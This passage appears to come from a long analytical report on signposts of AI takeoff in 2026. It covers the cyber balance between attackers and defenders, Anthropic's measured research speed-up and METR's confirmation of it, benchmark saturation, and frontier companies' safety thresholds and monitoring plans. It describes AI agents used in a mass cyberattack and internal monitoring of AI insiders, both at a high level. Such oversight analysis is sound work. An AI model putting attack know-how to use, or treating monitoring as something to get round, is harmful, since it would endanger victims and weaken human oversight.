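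In the spring of 2026, Mythos became the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks, as Anthropic reported in May. That result, like Kimi K3.1 Pro's in December, measures only how well a model attacks, because the simulated networks have no active defenders.

To measure whether AI favors attackers or defenders, testers would need to run the same attacks against human defenders and then against defenders who also have AI. Suppose human attackers beat human defenders 20% of the time, AI attackers beat human defenders 60% of the time, and AI attackers beat defenders who also have AI 15% of the time. In this case, AI triples the attackers' success rate against human defenders, but once both sides have AI, attackers do worse than when neither did. A test without defenders would show only the improvement in attacks.

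Such a test would also help evaluate a claim about which side benefits more. *Deception and Detection*, an article in *International Security*, argues that defense gains more from AI automation because attacks require creative deception, but a model can do well in an undefended network without deceiving anyone. Anthropic reports at least one example of AI helping with live defense, in which Mythos helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

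Real attacks are the most direct evidence of harm. On August 31, one person using a cheap open-weight model set a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management server used in schools and offices. The agents first broke in less than four hours later, and the next morning they compromised 11 organizations in 26 seconds. The security firm GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools, according to Ezra and Zhang.

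This campaign shows that one person can now run a large attack very quickly. It doesn't show that total harm has increased, because an attacker might have compromised many of the same organizations anyway. Comparable yearly totals for victims, recovery costs and ransom payments would help settle this. The totals should include all attacks, not just those traced to AI, because someone running a downloaded model leaves no record with its developer.

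VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities that it traced to Anthropic, and it takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But attackers would also leave these flaws alone if defenders had fixed them in time. Both explanations predict a low number, so the finding's likelihood ratio is close to 1. More informative measures would be how often attackers exploited flaws of similar severity that Anthropic did not find, and how quickly users received each fix.

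### Whether the Mythos head start worked

Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos to give defenders time. On April 7, 2026, it started Project Glasswing, which gave early access to organizations including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. About 50 partners were using the model by late May. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report, that comparable models had arrived. The partners therefore had a head start of four to five months.

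The partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from April to July by Anthropic's count, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher because it surveyed only some of the partners. The benefit depends on how many of these vulnerabilities the partners fixed, and how many of those fixes users installed, before August.

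Firefox provides the strongest evidence that the head start helps defenders. Its chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Firefox 150 alone fixed 271 flaws that someone with a similar model might have found later. Yet GLM-5.3 produced attacks on all six versions that Epoch AI tested in the autumn. The head start seems to have reduced the number of old flaws in Firefox but left users exposed each time Mozilla published a new fix.

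In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that almost none of the flaws Mythos found had been patched by June and that Anthropic had not released enough detail to explain why. He also doubts that Mythos was as exceptional as Anthropic claimed. If other models could already find the same flaws in April, attackers had access to those models too, and defenders' real head start was shorter. Mozilla's experience counts against the strongest version of this argument, because Mythos found more than ten times as many Firefox flaws as Claude Opus 4.6 had.

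Without a comparison group, it is hard to know what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone. Testing GLM-5.3 on software from April and September would be more informative if it covered both Glasswing partners and similar companies outside the project. If the partners' software improved much more than the other companies' software, early access probably helped. Anthropic chose partners that already had strong security teams, which would bias the comparison, but measuring the change since April would remove some of that bias.

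Anthropic can still give defenders an advantage by controlling who may use its newer models for security work. In a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cyber tasks, its safeguards stopped ordinary users on every task. The safeguards blocked nothing for vetted users with permission to test systems by attacking them, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. Such access controls can favor defenders without making the model weaker, until open models are as capable.

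Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes how the company is gradually shifting its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting patched software to users. This is sensible given the evidence from Firefox and Microsoft, because a few more months of early access would do little for organizations that already have more flaws than they can fix.

### What urgent patching costs

Defenders can reduce their exposure by installing fixes sooner, but a hurried fix can break the system it should protect. In November 2026, technology failures affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that some of these failures appeared to come from routine updates or security patches. The US director of national intelligence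 attributed the NSA's outage to efforts to patch flaws that AI had found. The government said it had no indication that the latest outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

*Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a similar warning about rushed fixes from former security officials. Whittaker (2026) instead blames decades of neglected technology and too little investment in *Outages keep piling up*. Both explanations could be right, because an old system with little backup is more likely to fail when someone changes it in a hurry.

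Faster attacks can cause outages even at organizations that nobody attacks, because they push defenders to install patches without testing them. In an invented example, a hospital normally tests each patch for five days before installing it. Skipping the test adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of a $1 million outage, for an expected cost of $9,000. If attackers can exploit the flaw within hours, each day of waiting carries a 0.05% chance of a $5 million breach, so the five-day test has an expected cost of $12,500. The hospital should therefore skip the test. If attackers needed a month, the hospital could test the patch with almost no risk of a breach.

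The hospital in this example now has more outages on average, even though it made the right choice. A measure that counts only successful attacks would miss this increase. Organizations could track it by recording the hours of downtime caused by emergency security patches and comparing the total with 2025. The November outages alone are weak evidence of a trend, because they were few and had several causes.

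### Who wins in the long run

Defenders have several lasting advantages. They have full access to their own code and can check it before anyone else sees it. When a large software maker fixes a flaw, it can protect millions of people with the same update, while an attacker who loses that flaw has to find another. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favors defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before a fix exists.)

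Anthropic expects a dangerous interim period followed by much safer software, as developers learn to catch flaws before release. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts this pattern when investment keeps growing. Mozilla's large increase in fixes also fits it, although Mozilla has more resources and better access to AI than most open-source projects.

Attackers may have a lasting advantage because much of the world can't patch quickly. Some equipment runs for decades, and some flaws can't be fixed without changing a technical standard that many companies share. The victims of the August campaign were still unprotected four days after the flaws became public. AI could help such organizations install updates, but they would still sometimes need to test them, buy new equipment or schedule downtime.

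Defenders also can't finish clearing out flaws if developers keep adding them in new code. Suppose a company uses AI to write eight times as much code, with as many flaws per line as before. It would need new checks that catch seven out of eight flaws just to release the same number as before. The Hacker News says that AI-written patches can also introduce security problems. The share of flaws that developers catch before release is therefore an important long-run signpost, and companies could measure it by scanning old and new releases with the same model.

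AI seems more likely to favor defenders of browsers and cloud services, whose makers can update them centrally, than defenders of schools, factories and power plants. In late 2026, though, attackers still appear to have the advantage in the days between a fix's publication and its installation, even on a browser that is updated often. Defenders may eventually gain the advantage for some kinds of software while attackers keep it for others, so a single global average could hide where the danger is greatest.

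Measurements showing that AI favors cyber defenders would be weak evidence that it also favors defense against biological threats. Lohn points out that cyber conflict is entirely digital, so AI developers can train and test models on the relevant tasks with quick feedback. Biological attacks and defenses both involve slow physical work, and a government can't distribute a vaccine as quickly as Mozilla distributes an update.

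## Grading the indicators and combining them into one judgment

The table compares four families of indicators: developer gaps, research speed-ups, open models and the cyber balance. They differ in how soon their readings become public and how often those readings are misleading. The warning times and grades are rough judgments, because none of these developments is complete yet.

| | Gaps between developers | Speed-up of AI research | Lag to open models | Cyber balance |
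|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it separates | A large lead from a small one | A fast takeoff from a slow one | Capabilities a few companies control from ones anyone can use | An advantage to attackers from one to defenders |
| Typical delay before a reading is public | Days for released models, three to four months for unreleased ones | Months for surveys, about a year for outside confirmation | A few days to a month after the weights appear | Hours to weeks for single attacks, months for repair rates, a year or more for total harm |
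| Who holds the data | Testing organizations, and the companies for unreleased models | The companies | Anyone who can run the model | Software makers, security firms and victims |
| Main source of false alarms | Release dates a few weeks apart | One large training run, or optimistic staff | Models tuned to public tests | Unchecked bug counts, and tests without defenders |
| Main source of missed alarms | Unreleased models | Saturated tests and withheld evidence | Skills that run ahead of a model's general score | Unreported attacks, and averages that hide slow patchers |
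| Likely warning time | Several months if the leader pulls away gradually | Less than a year if growth compounds, years if it does not | Four to seven months from the closed model's announcement | From nothing to a few months |
| Timeliness | Fair | Poor | Good | Mixed |
| Reliability | Fair | Fair on direction, poor on size | Fairly good | Poor |

The lag of open models behind closed ones gets the best grades because outsiders can download the open models and repeat the tests. The research speed-up is the most important indicator of takeoff speed, but outsiders learn about it late and can check little of what they learn.

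A single grade for the cyber balance hides some disagreement among its indicators. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that the discovery of software flaws was far above its normal rate and that cybercrime was at about its normal rate. Someone who tracked only one of these indicators would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

### A test on Anthropic's acceleration

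One episode is far enough along to test some of these grades. Anthropic's pace of progress changed around October 2025, and METR published its confirmation of the change about 13 months later, on November 5, 2026. AP (2026) reported it the same day. METR's study took only about 11 weeks of that time. For most of the rest, no outside evaluator was examining the question with comparable access.

Outsiders had other evidence in the meantime. Anthropic published staff surveys, a trend analysis and several system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Redwood Research and Epoch AI made their own estimates, and Kwa (2026) published his calculation based on Anthropic's code output. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Anthropic's August risk report, and Mowshowitz collects the later estimates.

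To compare the surveys with the other readings, someone has to convert researcher uplift into a pace of progress. Redwood Research suggests this formula, which assumes that the computing power available for experiments stays the same:

progress speed-up = 1/3 + 2/3 × uplift^0.55

| Date | What outsiders could see | Pace of progress it implied (old pace = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Heavy AI users at Anthropic report a median uplift of 2 | 1.3 |
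| April 2026 | Anthropic's staff report an average uplift (geometric mean) of about 4 | 1.75 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's trend analysis of its own capability index | 1.86 to 4.28 |
| April 2026 | Redwood Research's estimate of AI's effect | 1.15 to 1.2 |
| April 2026 | Epoch AI's test on public data | 2 to 3, but starting in 2024 |
| July 2026 | Kwa's calculation from code output | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's public risk report | Less than 2 |
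| September 2026 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| November 2026 | METR's main estimate | 1.9 |

Anthropic had therefore published something close to METR's answer seven months earlier. Its April analysis put the rise in slope at 1.86 if the bend came with Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and at 4.28 if it came with Opus 4.6 (February).

Observers had good reasons to be cautious. Only one model, Claude Mythos Preview, was far above the old line, by 5.8 points, so they could not tell a one-time jump from a lasting change of slope. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only one point above the line, but this was little evidence that the frontier had returned to its old pace, because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos and did not advance Anthropic's frontier.

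The change took longer to show in public benchmark trends. Scores for released models alone could not rule out a one-time jump at Mythos, mainly because Anthropic had released too few models since the bend to establish a new slope. The release delay contributed less, since a constant delay of three or four months would have postponed detection by only that long.

METR was able to add scores for unreleased models, dating each from the day most of Anthropic's staff could use it. dprkay noticed that two of these models share dates with public models and suspects that they are different versions of the same underlying systems as the public ones. If so, their scores are closer to repeat measurements than to new evidence.

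Revenue was an indicator that did not depend on benchmarks. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total's growth rate would have risen even if neither company's did.

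### Which signals people believed

Staff surveys gave the earliest signal, and few outsiders believed them. METR's 2025 trial had found that developers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them, so it was reasonable to discount what Anthropic's staff said. But the trial had tested tools from early 2025, and by spring skeptics were still using the error it measured to correct new surveys. METR (2026) tried to update the trial but called its newer data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up had grown. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

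Taken at face value, April's fourfold uplift implies a pace of 1.75, close to the figure of about 1.7 that METR's later estimates imply for AI's contribution alone, though the match may be luck. According to Brinsa, the twelvefold uplift that staff reported in October came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. By the same formula, that uplift implies a pace of 2.9, above the top of METR's confidence interval. Over the year, the surveys correctly showed that AI's help was growing but were a poor guide to its size.

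Forecasters who corrected for staff optimism made estimates that were too low. In April, Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt thought that AI made engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI about 1.6 times as fast, but overall progress at most 1.2 times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In another forecast from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that the pace of research would double by about early 2028.

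Greenblatt's miss may be smaller than it looks. His April estimate covered only AI's contribution, whereas METR's 1.9 includes every cause. If his forecast for the year also covered only AI's contribution, it should be compared with 1.7, or with about 1.3 on METR's lower estimate, which is the top of his range. He had also revised his view early, writing in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that he had expected progress to be slower in 2026 than in 2025 but now expected it to be faster. He had expected AI's time horizon to be four times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's test, but found it was about twenty times as long.

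METR's confirmation changed many minds at once. Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. Mowshowitz had expected something similar and was surprised that so many people, including METR's own team, were surprised.

The published estimate had barely moved, from Anthropic's last figure of about 1.7 before the report to METR's 1.9. But people with no stake in a high or low answer had now seen the internal evidence and reached their own conclusion. That is a good reason to update, though it requires a lot of trust in METR because most of the evidence is still secret. Brinsa reports that METR itself said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

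METR's estimate is also too uncertain to judge the other estimates by. If the true pace was nearer 1.3, Greenblatt's forecast was good and the April survey was badly wrong. The episode is stronger evidence about delay than about accuracy. An outside study that began in April, when the slope analysis came out, might have finished by July. It would have had fewer unreleased models to study, so it might have found only that the question should be revisited in the autumn.

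### Tests that saturate

As models approach the top of a test, the same real improvement raises their scores less and less. According to the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should gain 47 percentage points on the ARC-AGI benchmark. A rise from 170 to 180 should lift its score only from 99.3% to 99.9%, which an observer could easily mistake for a plateau.

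Saturation can cause false alarms too. Once models can do nearly everything on a test, their scores depend on the few tasks left, and one lucky success can look like a leap. METR's time horizons reached this point in early 2026. In February, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* quoted METR's Joel Becker as "increasingly nervous" about METR's measurements, because the range of possible values for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide. By April, Greenblatt considered the horizon at a 50% success rate mostly saturated. He still found the 80% horizon usable, at a little over an hour for the best public models, but thought niche tasks increasingly determined it.

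A test can also stop tracking the change that matters before models reach its maximum score. Epoch AI's April study looked for acceleration in four measures and found it in three. The fourth was an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such limits. A government that used WeirdML as its only signpost would have seen no acceleration.

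The usual advice is to replace a test before it saturates. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month and hidden question sets under strict access controls, since leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. The old and new tests have to overlap long enough to score the same models on both. Otherwise the trend line breaks at the changeover, and nobody can tell whether the pace of progress changed or the break came only from switching tests.

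### Measures that companies have reason to shade

A company can mislead without publishing a false number. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2," which was the threshold in its safety policy. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

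Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public wording may have been its honest view. But a reader could not tell from that wording whether the company was at 1.1 or 1.97, so the statement had a likelihood ratio of about 1 for distinguishing those two cases.

The same problem recurred in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling caused by AI and said external testing was consistent with this. METR had tested the model on five tasks over ten business days. In its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, METR (2026) cautioned that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold."

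A company can also slant a measure by choosing how to convert it. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the uplift it then observed. Its staff had reported an uplift of 4, which suggests that doubling the pace required an uplift of about 40 and was still far off. Greenblatt's formula gives a requirement of about 5. By October, staff were reporting an uplift of 12 and METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, which is hard to reconcile with a requirement of 40. Anthropic may have used a cautious model of research, but it had not published one that others could check.

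Survey wording can change the result even more. Greenblatt thinks that people asked how many times longer their present work would take without AI might give answers between 3 and 20. But people now choose work that suits AI, and would do different work without it. If asked how many times faster they would have to work to give up AI willingly, they would answer about 1.6.

Shading can also exaggerate progress. Sarma and colleagues report that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard, under conditions that did not reflect the released model. They also cite research in which outside testers often got substantially lower scores than developers had reported.

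The simplest defense is to require a number with a range instead of a verdict about a threshold. The company should also publish its survey questions and conversion formula before collecting the answers. An outside reader who sees the private report could then state whether the public summary gives a fair impression. METR did this in this case, but almost three months later.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

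A forecast about AI can affect how AI develops. Sarma and colleagues compare this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy." Chip companies came to use it as a schedule because each expected to lose to its rivals if it fell behind.

Forecasts of rapid AI progress can work in the same way, by attracting money and talent. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* If governments and investors believe this, they may approve and fund more data centers, which makes the forecast more likely to come true. If it did come true, that would then be weaker evidence that the forecaster understood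 AI.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down because AI was doing more and more of the work of creating its successors. If they did, progress would slow, and critics might conclude there had been no danger. To avoid this confusion, forecasters could give one probability that progress doubles again if companies carry on as before, and another if companies limit their training runs. Only the forecast whose condition came true would count toward their record.

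Measurements have the same effect when they reveal how to go faster. Anthropic gave this reason for withholding details from METR's report. The argument is plausible for training methods and bottlenecks, but much weaker for a single figure such as the pace of progress, which rivals could not easily copy.

Forecasts also influence other forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors can be correlated. After November, many people moved their dates for advanced AI forward because of the same METR report, so ten such revisions contain little more information than one.

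### How to combine two readings

The main risk in combining indicators is that their errors may be correlated. In an example with invented numbers, an analyst wants to know whether AI progress at a company is compounding and starts at odds of 1 to 3, or 25%.

The first reading is a steeper slope on a capability index. The analyst judges it three times as likely if growth is compounding as if it is not:

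1/3 × 3 = 1, or even odds

The second reading is a longer time horizon, which the analyst judges twice as likely if growth is compounding as if it is not. If this reading is independent of the first, it raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%.

But suppose both measures use many of the same coding tasks. A company that had trained heavily on such tasks would do well on both, whether or not growth was compounding. The analyst therefore has to ask how likely the second reading was once the first was known:

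| | Chance of the second reading if growth is compounding | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The readings are independent | 60% | 30% | 2 | 67% |
| The readings share a benchmark | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 55% |

In the second case, once the steep slope had been observed, a long time horizon was likely under either regime, so it adds little evidence. A third reading from the same tasks would add even less.

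An unrelated reading can shift the odds more than several of these, and it can shift them in the opposite direction. Suppose the analyst then learns that the company had tripled its computing power for experiments. That gives the steep slope another explanation, and the analyst judges the news half as likely if growth is compounding as if it is not. The odds fall from 1.2 to 0.6, a probability of about 38%.

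Grouping all the alternatives as "not compounding" can also hide what the analyst has learned from a reading. Suppose instead that the analyst keeps three hypotheses separate and the steeper slope continues for a second year. The numbers are again invented.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance that the slope stays steep | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding growth | 25% | 90% | 34% |
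| A faster but steady pace | 45% | 90% | 61% |
| A one-time jump | 30% | 10% | 5% |

The reading nearly rules out the one-time jump and raises the probabilities of compounding and a steady pace in the same proportion, so it doesn't help distinguish between those two. An analyst who reported only that the probability of compounding had risen from 25% to 34% would leave out the more important result.

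### The readings of December 2026

The evidence on takeoff speed in December 2026 resembles that last table. METR's report counts strongly against a one-time jump at Anthropic, because the newer unreleased models stayed on the steeper line. It counts moderately in favor of AI as the main cause. It only slightly favors compounding growth over a faster steady pace.

The supporting evidence from Anthropic consists of the staff polls, the code counts and the index, all covering the same year. A larger model would have improved all three at once, so together they deserve more weight than a single reading but much less than three independent ones.

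OpenAI's rising success on delegated research tasks is more independent evidence, because it comes from a different company and a different kind of measure. It is good evidence that AI is becoming more useful in research, but both hypotheses predict that. Google's report of no significant speed-up is mild evidence against compounding, though an early start to Google's acceleration could have hidden a speed-up. Public trends do not settle the matter either. Epoch AI tried eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. For the three measures that had accelerated, a pair of straight lines fitted best, but several of the faster-growing curves fitted about as well.

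Davidson moves further toward compounding than this suggests. In the first version of his post, he argues that anyone who accepts the faster pace must believe at least one stage of the feedback loop is stronger than they thought. Someone who doubts that AI supplied much extra labor must conclude that a given amount of research effort produces more progress than they had assumed. This argument is a useful check on skeptics who dismiss each piece of evidence separately. Tadepalli's explanation is the exception, because extra computing power for experiments would speed up progress without making any stage stronger.

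Someone who began with low odds on compounding growth should therefore have raised them in 2026, but by much less than the number of alarming headlines would suggest, because the evidence supports a faster steady pace at least as well. The evidence supports earlier full automation of AI research more strongly than it supports either kind of growth, because automation would also arrive sooner at a steady pace double the old speed.

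The evidence on leads is strong for released models. Several organizations using different tests found that the three leading companies were within a few months of one another and the best Chinese models were less than a year behind. These tests leave out unreleased models, so their agreement is not evidence against a larger lead inside a company. If Anthropic's pace has really doubled while Google's has not, a hidden gap could be growing, but differences in baselines and indexes may explain much of that contrast.

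Attackers seem to have the advantage in the days after a fix appears and against organizations that patch slowly. Defenders have better long-run prospects where a software maker can update everyone at once. The cyber readings therefore do not combine into a single answer. The attackers' advantage is more urgent because open models match the leading ones within months, so attackers can expect to have a new hacking capability in that time.

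### The combinations that remain open

A large public lead is very unlikely for now, which removes half of the eight combinations if "lead" means released models. Three broad possibilities remain once unreleased models count too:

| Lead | Takeoff | How well it fits the readings | What it would mean for strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Faster but steady | Best overall | There is time to build resilience and negotiate, though less than at the old pace |
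| Small | Compounding | Plausible | A lead of a few months could become decisive, and slow responses would fail |
| Large, but hidden in unreleased models | Compounding | Weakly supported, but little evidence against it | Rivals may learn of the lead too late to negotiate, or wrongly suspect one and attack |

A hidden lead with a steady takeoff is also possible but less urgent, because the leader's releases would reveal the lead before it became decisive. In every case, attackers currently have the advantage over organizations that patch slowly, while either attackers or defenders could have the advantage in centrally updated software. Preparing schools, hospitals and power plants for cyberattacks is therefore worthwhile in every case, whereas a plan that depends on keeping a lead, or on having years to negotiate, is safe in only some.

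The most useful new measurement would be a quarterly score for the best internal model at each of the three leading companies, using the same private tasks, together with the computing power each company uses for training and experiments. This would provide evidence on two of the three unknowns. If scores accelerate again while computing power grows at its usual rate, compounding becomes much more likely. If scores keep rising in a straight line, a steady pace becomes much more likely. If the acceleration disappears after accounting for extra computing power, the feedback loop is weaker than METR's figures suggest. If one company's scores pull away from the others', that company has a hidden lead.

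An outside evaluator could publish the scores as differences between companies and the computing power as growth rates, which would reveal few of the companies' methods. The tasks would have to be hard enough to remain useful for several years, and include some without clear answers, so that the measure did not saturate as METR's time horizons did. One reading would be enough to compare the companies' internal models. Confirming a change of pace would take at least two more readings, or six months, which is still less than half the time it took to confirm the last change.

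## Deciding who watches and who acts

A quarterly score for each company's best internal model would give useful warning only if somebody received it, understood it and had already agreed on a response. For each actor that might take on this role, it helps to ask what information it can see, what it has promised to do at which scores, what powers it has, and what it would lose by acting.

| Actor | What it can see | What it has promised | Powers | What it would lose by acting |
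|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Nearly everything about themselves, little about rivals | Specific plans, at thresholds they wrote themselves | Can slow their own work at once | Revenue, and possibly their lead |
| Outside evaluators | What companies agree to show them | To publish what they find | Publicity | Future access |
| US government | Public models, and some models before release | No published reading for research speed-up | Export controls, subpoenas | Part of a short lead over China |
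| UK government | Models that companies share with its testers | No published reading | Technical advice and public pressure | The companies' cooperation |
| European Union | Documents from companies that sell models in Europe | To enforce the AI Act, which has no reading for research speed-up | Demands for information, fines | Early access to new models |
| Chinese government | Chinese companies, and public foreign models | No published reading | Can block public releases in China | Ground to American rivals |
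| Investors | Securities filings and public results | Nothing | Can sell their shares | Part of their investment |

The companies have the best information and can slow down the fastest, but they also have the most to lose. Governments have stronger powers but much less information.

### The wording of Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has written down a trigger for the speed-up of AI research, published readings against it and then announced that it had met it. The rule is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company plans as its models become more capable. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, which has three conditions:

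- Anthropic observes, or expects, two years' worth of progress at the baseline pace within a single year;
- automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power;
- the trend, if it continued, would probably produce even greater acceleration.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic compares its pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Suppose its index used to rise 14 points a year and now rises 28. If AI caused the increase, the pace has doubled. But if a better training method caused it, 28 becomes the fastest pace without AI, and the company would have to reach 56 points a year to meet the threshold.

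In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its 2025 speed-up, but it also thought AI had become a key reason the faster pace continued. Someone still has to decide whether a few fast months in 2025 count as "extended" progress without AI, and at present that decision is Anthropic's.

The word "expect" makes the trigger earlier but harder to check. Benchmark trends reflect research that has already happened, so a company that waits for them may act too late. An outsider can in principle examine a measured speed-up, but a forecast depends on the company's own assumptions about models that do not exist yet.

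### From "less than 2" to "met"

Anthropic's public position changed considerably in three months.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 15 | Last day that Anthropic's August risk report covers |
| August | Anthropic publicly puts the speed-up from AI at less than 2, while its private version calls exceeding 2 plausible |
| October 26 | Anthropic warns investors that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterward |
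| November 2 | Anthropic adds that this has already happened to it, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR publishes its study, and its view that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold |
| November 9 | Anthropic judges that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
| November 10 | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

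METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. They disagreed about an early warning threshold, which a company can cross while the danger is still small. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by July 15. Cotra read METR's study and the policy on November 6 and concluded that Anthropic already had.

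The statements of November 9 and 10 are compatible, because the first was about one model and Anthropic based the second on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Outsiders cannot tell which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic redacted the forecasts that METR saw, among other material.

If the threshold was crossed by July 15, Anthropic took 118 days to announce it. Uncertainty could explain much of that delay without bad faith. METR's own estimate of the pace had an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody could have established whether the true figure was just above or just below 2. A threshold stated as a probability would have worked better. Given a private estimate just under 2 and a stated possibility that the true figure was higher, a rule triggered by a one-in-four chance of a doubling would probably have applied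 in August.

Anthropic can also change the rule. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the policy changes since the previous report. Updating a threshold can be sensible, because many go out of date. But a company that writes the rule, measures its own progress and decides whether it has met the rule can relax any of the three without much resistance.

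### What Anthropic did next

When the threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to enter what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behavior by human or AI insiders. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' goals and behavior, and internal testing that finds more weaknesses in its safeguards than its public bug-bounty programs do. None of these plans requires it to stop training models. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

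On November 10, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom, so someone who did not read securities filings could easily have missed the news.

Dario Amodei set out more concrete steps in an essay on November 30. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic would, among other steps, wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and delay its next model's pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies.

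It is unclear how much of this the threshold caused. Amodei had called for a slower pace eleven weeks earlier, well before the determination, and might have taken the same steps without it. When a company announces a measure, it could settle such questions by stating which reading prompted the measure.

The 14-day wait slows Anthropic only slightly, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose, for illustration, that they make progress 2 times as fast with the old model as they would without AI, and 2.2 times as fast with the new one. During the wait, the company would make as much progress as it would in 28 days without AI, instead of 30.8, a loss of less than three days. Häggström (2026) calls the offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The waits would add up to only 84 days even over six more generations of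 models.

The longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require would matter more. Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 came out about ten weeks apart. At that rate, a 60- to 90-day wait would keep each model out of research until roughly when its successor was ready.

The six-week delay is also a more serious sacrifice. The median model stays at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index for only about seven weeks, so Anthropic could lose first place by waiting six. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's filing as an argument that it will lose to its rivals if it does not automate AI research, and concludes that Anthropic does not intend to slow down on its own beyond steps such as admitting evaluators. The November delay goes somewhat further than he expected, but a company that believes its survival depends on automating research has a strong reason to keep such delays short.

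In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes another promise from Amodei's essay. Amodei believes AI can be built safely, but writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." This is the strongest of the commitments, but it has no signpost attached. To turn it into a trigger, Anthropic would have to name the evidence that would change its mind.

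### The thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Like Anthropic, each company has one test for how much AI accelerates progress and another for whether it can replace researchers.

| | Test based on pace | Test based on ability | Planned response |
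|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the baseline pace, observed or expected | Replaces all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | More monitoring, security, testing and reporting |
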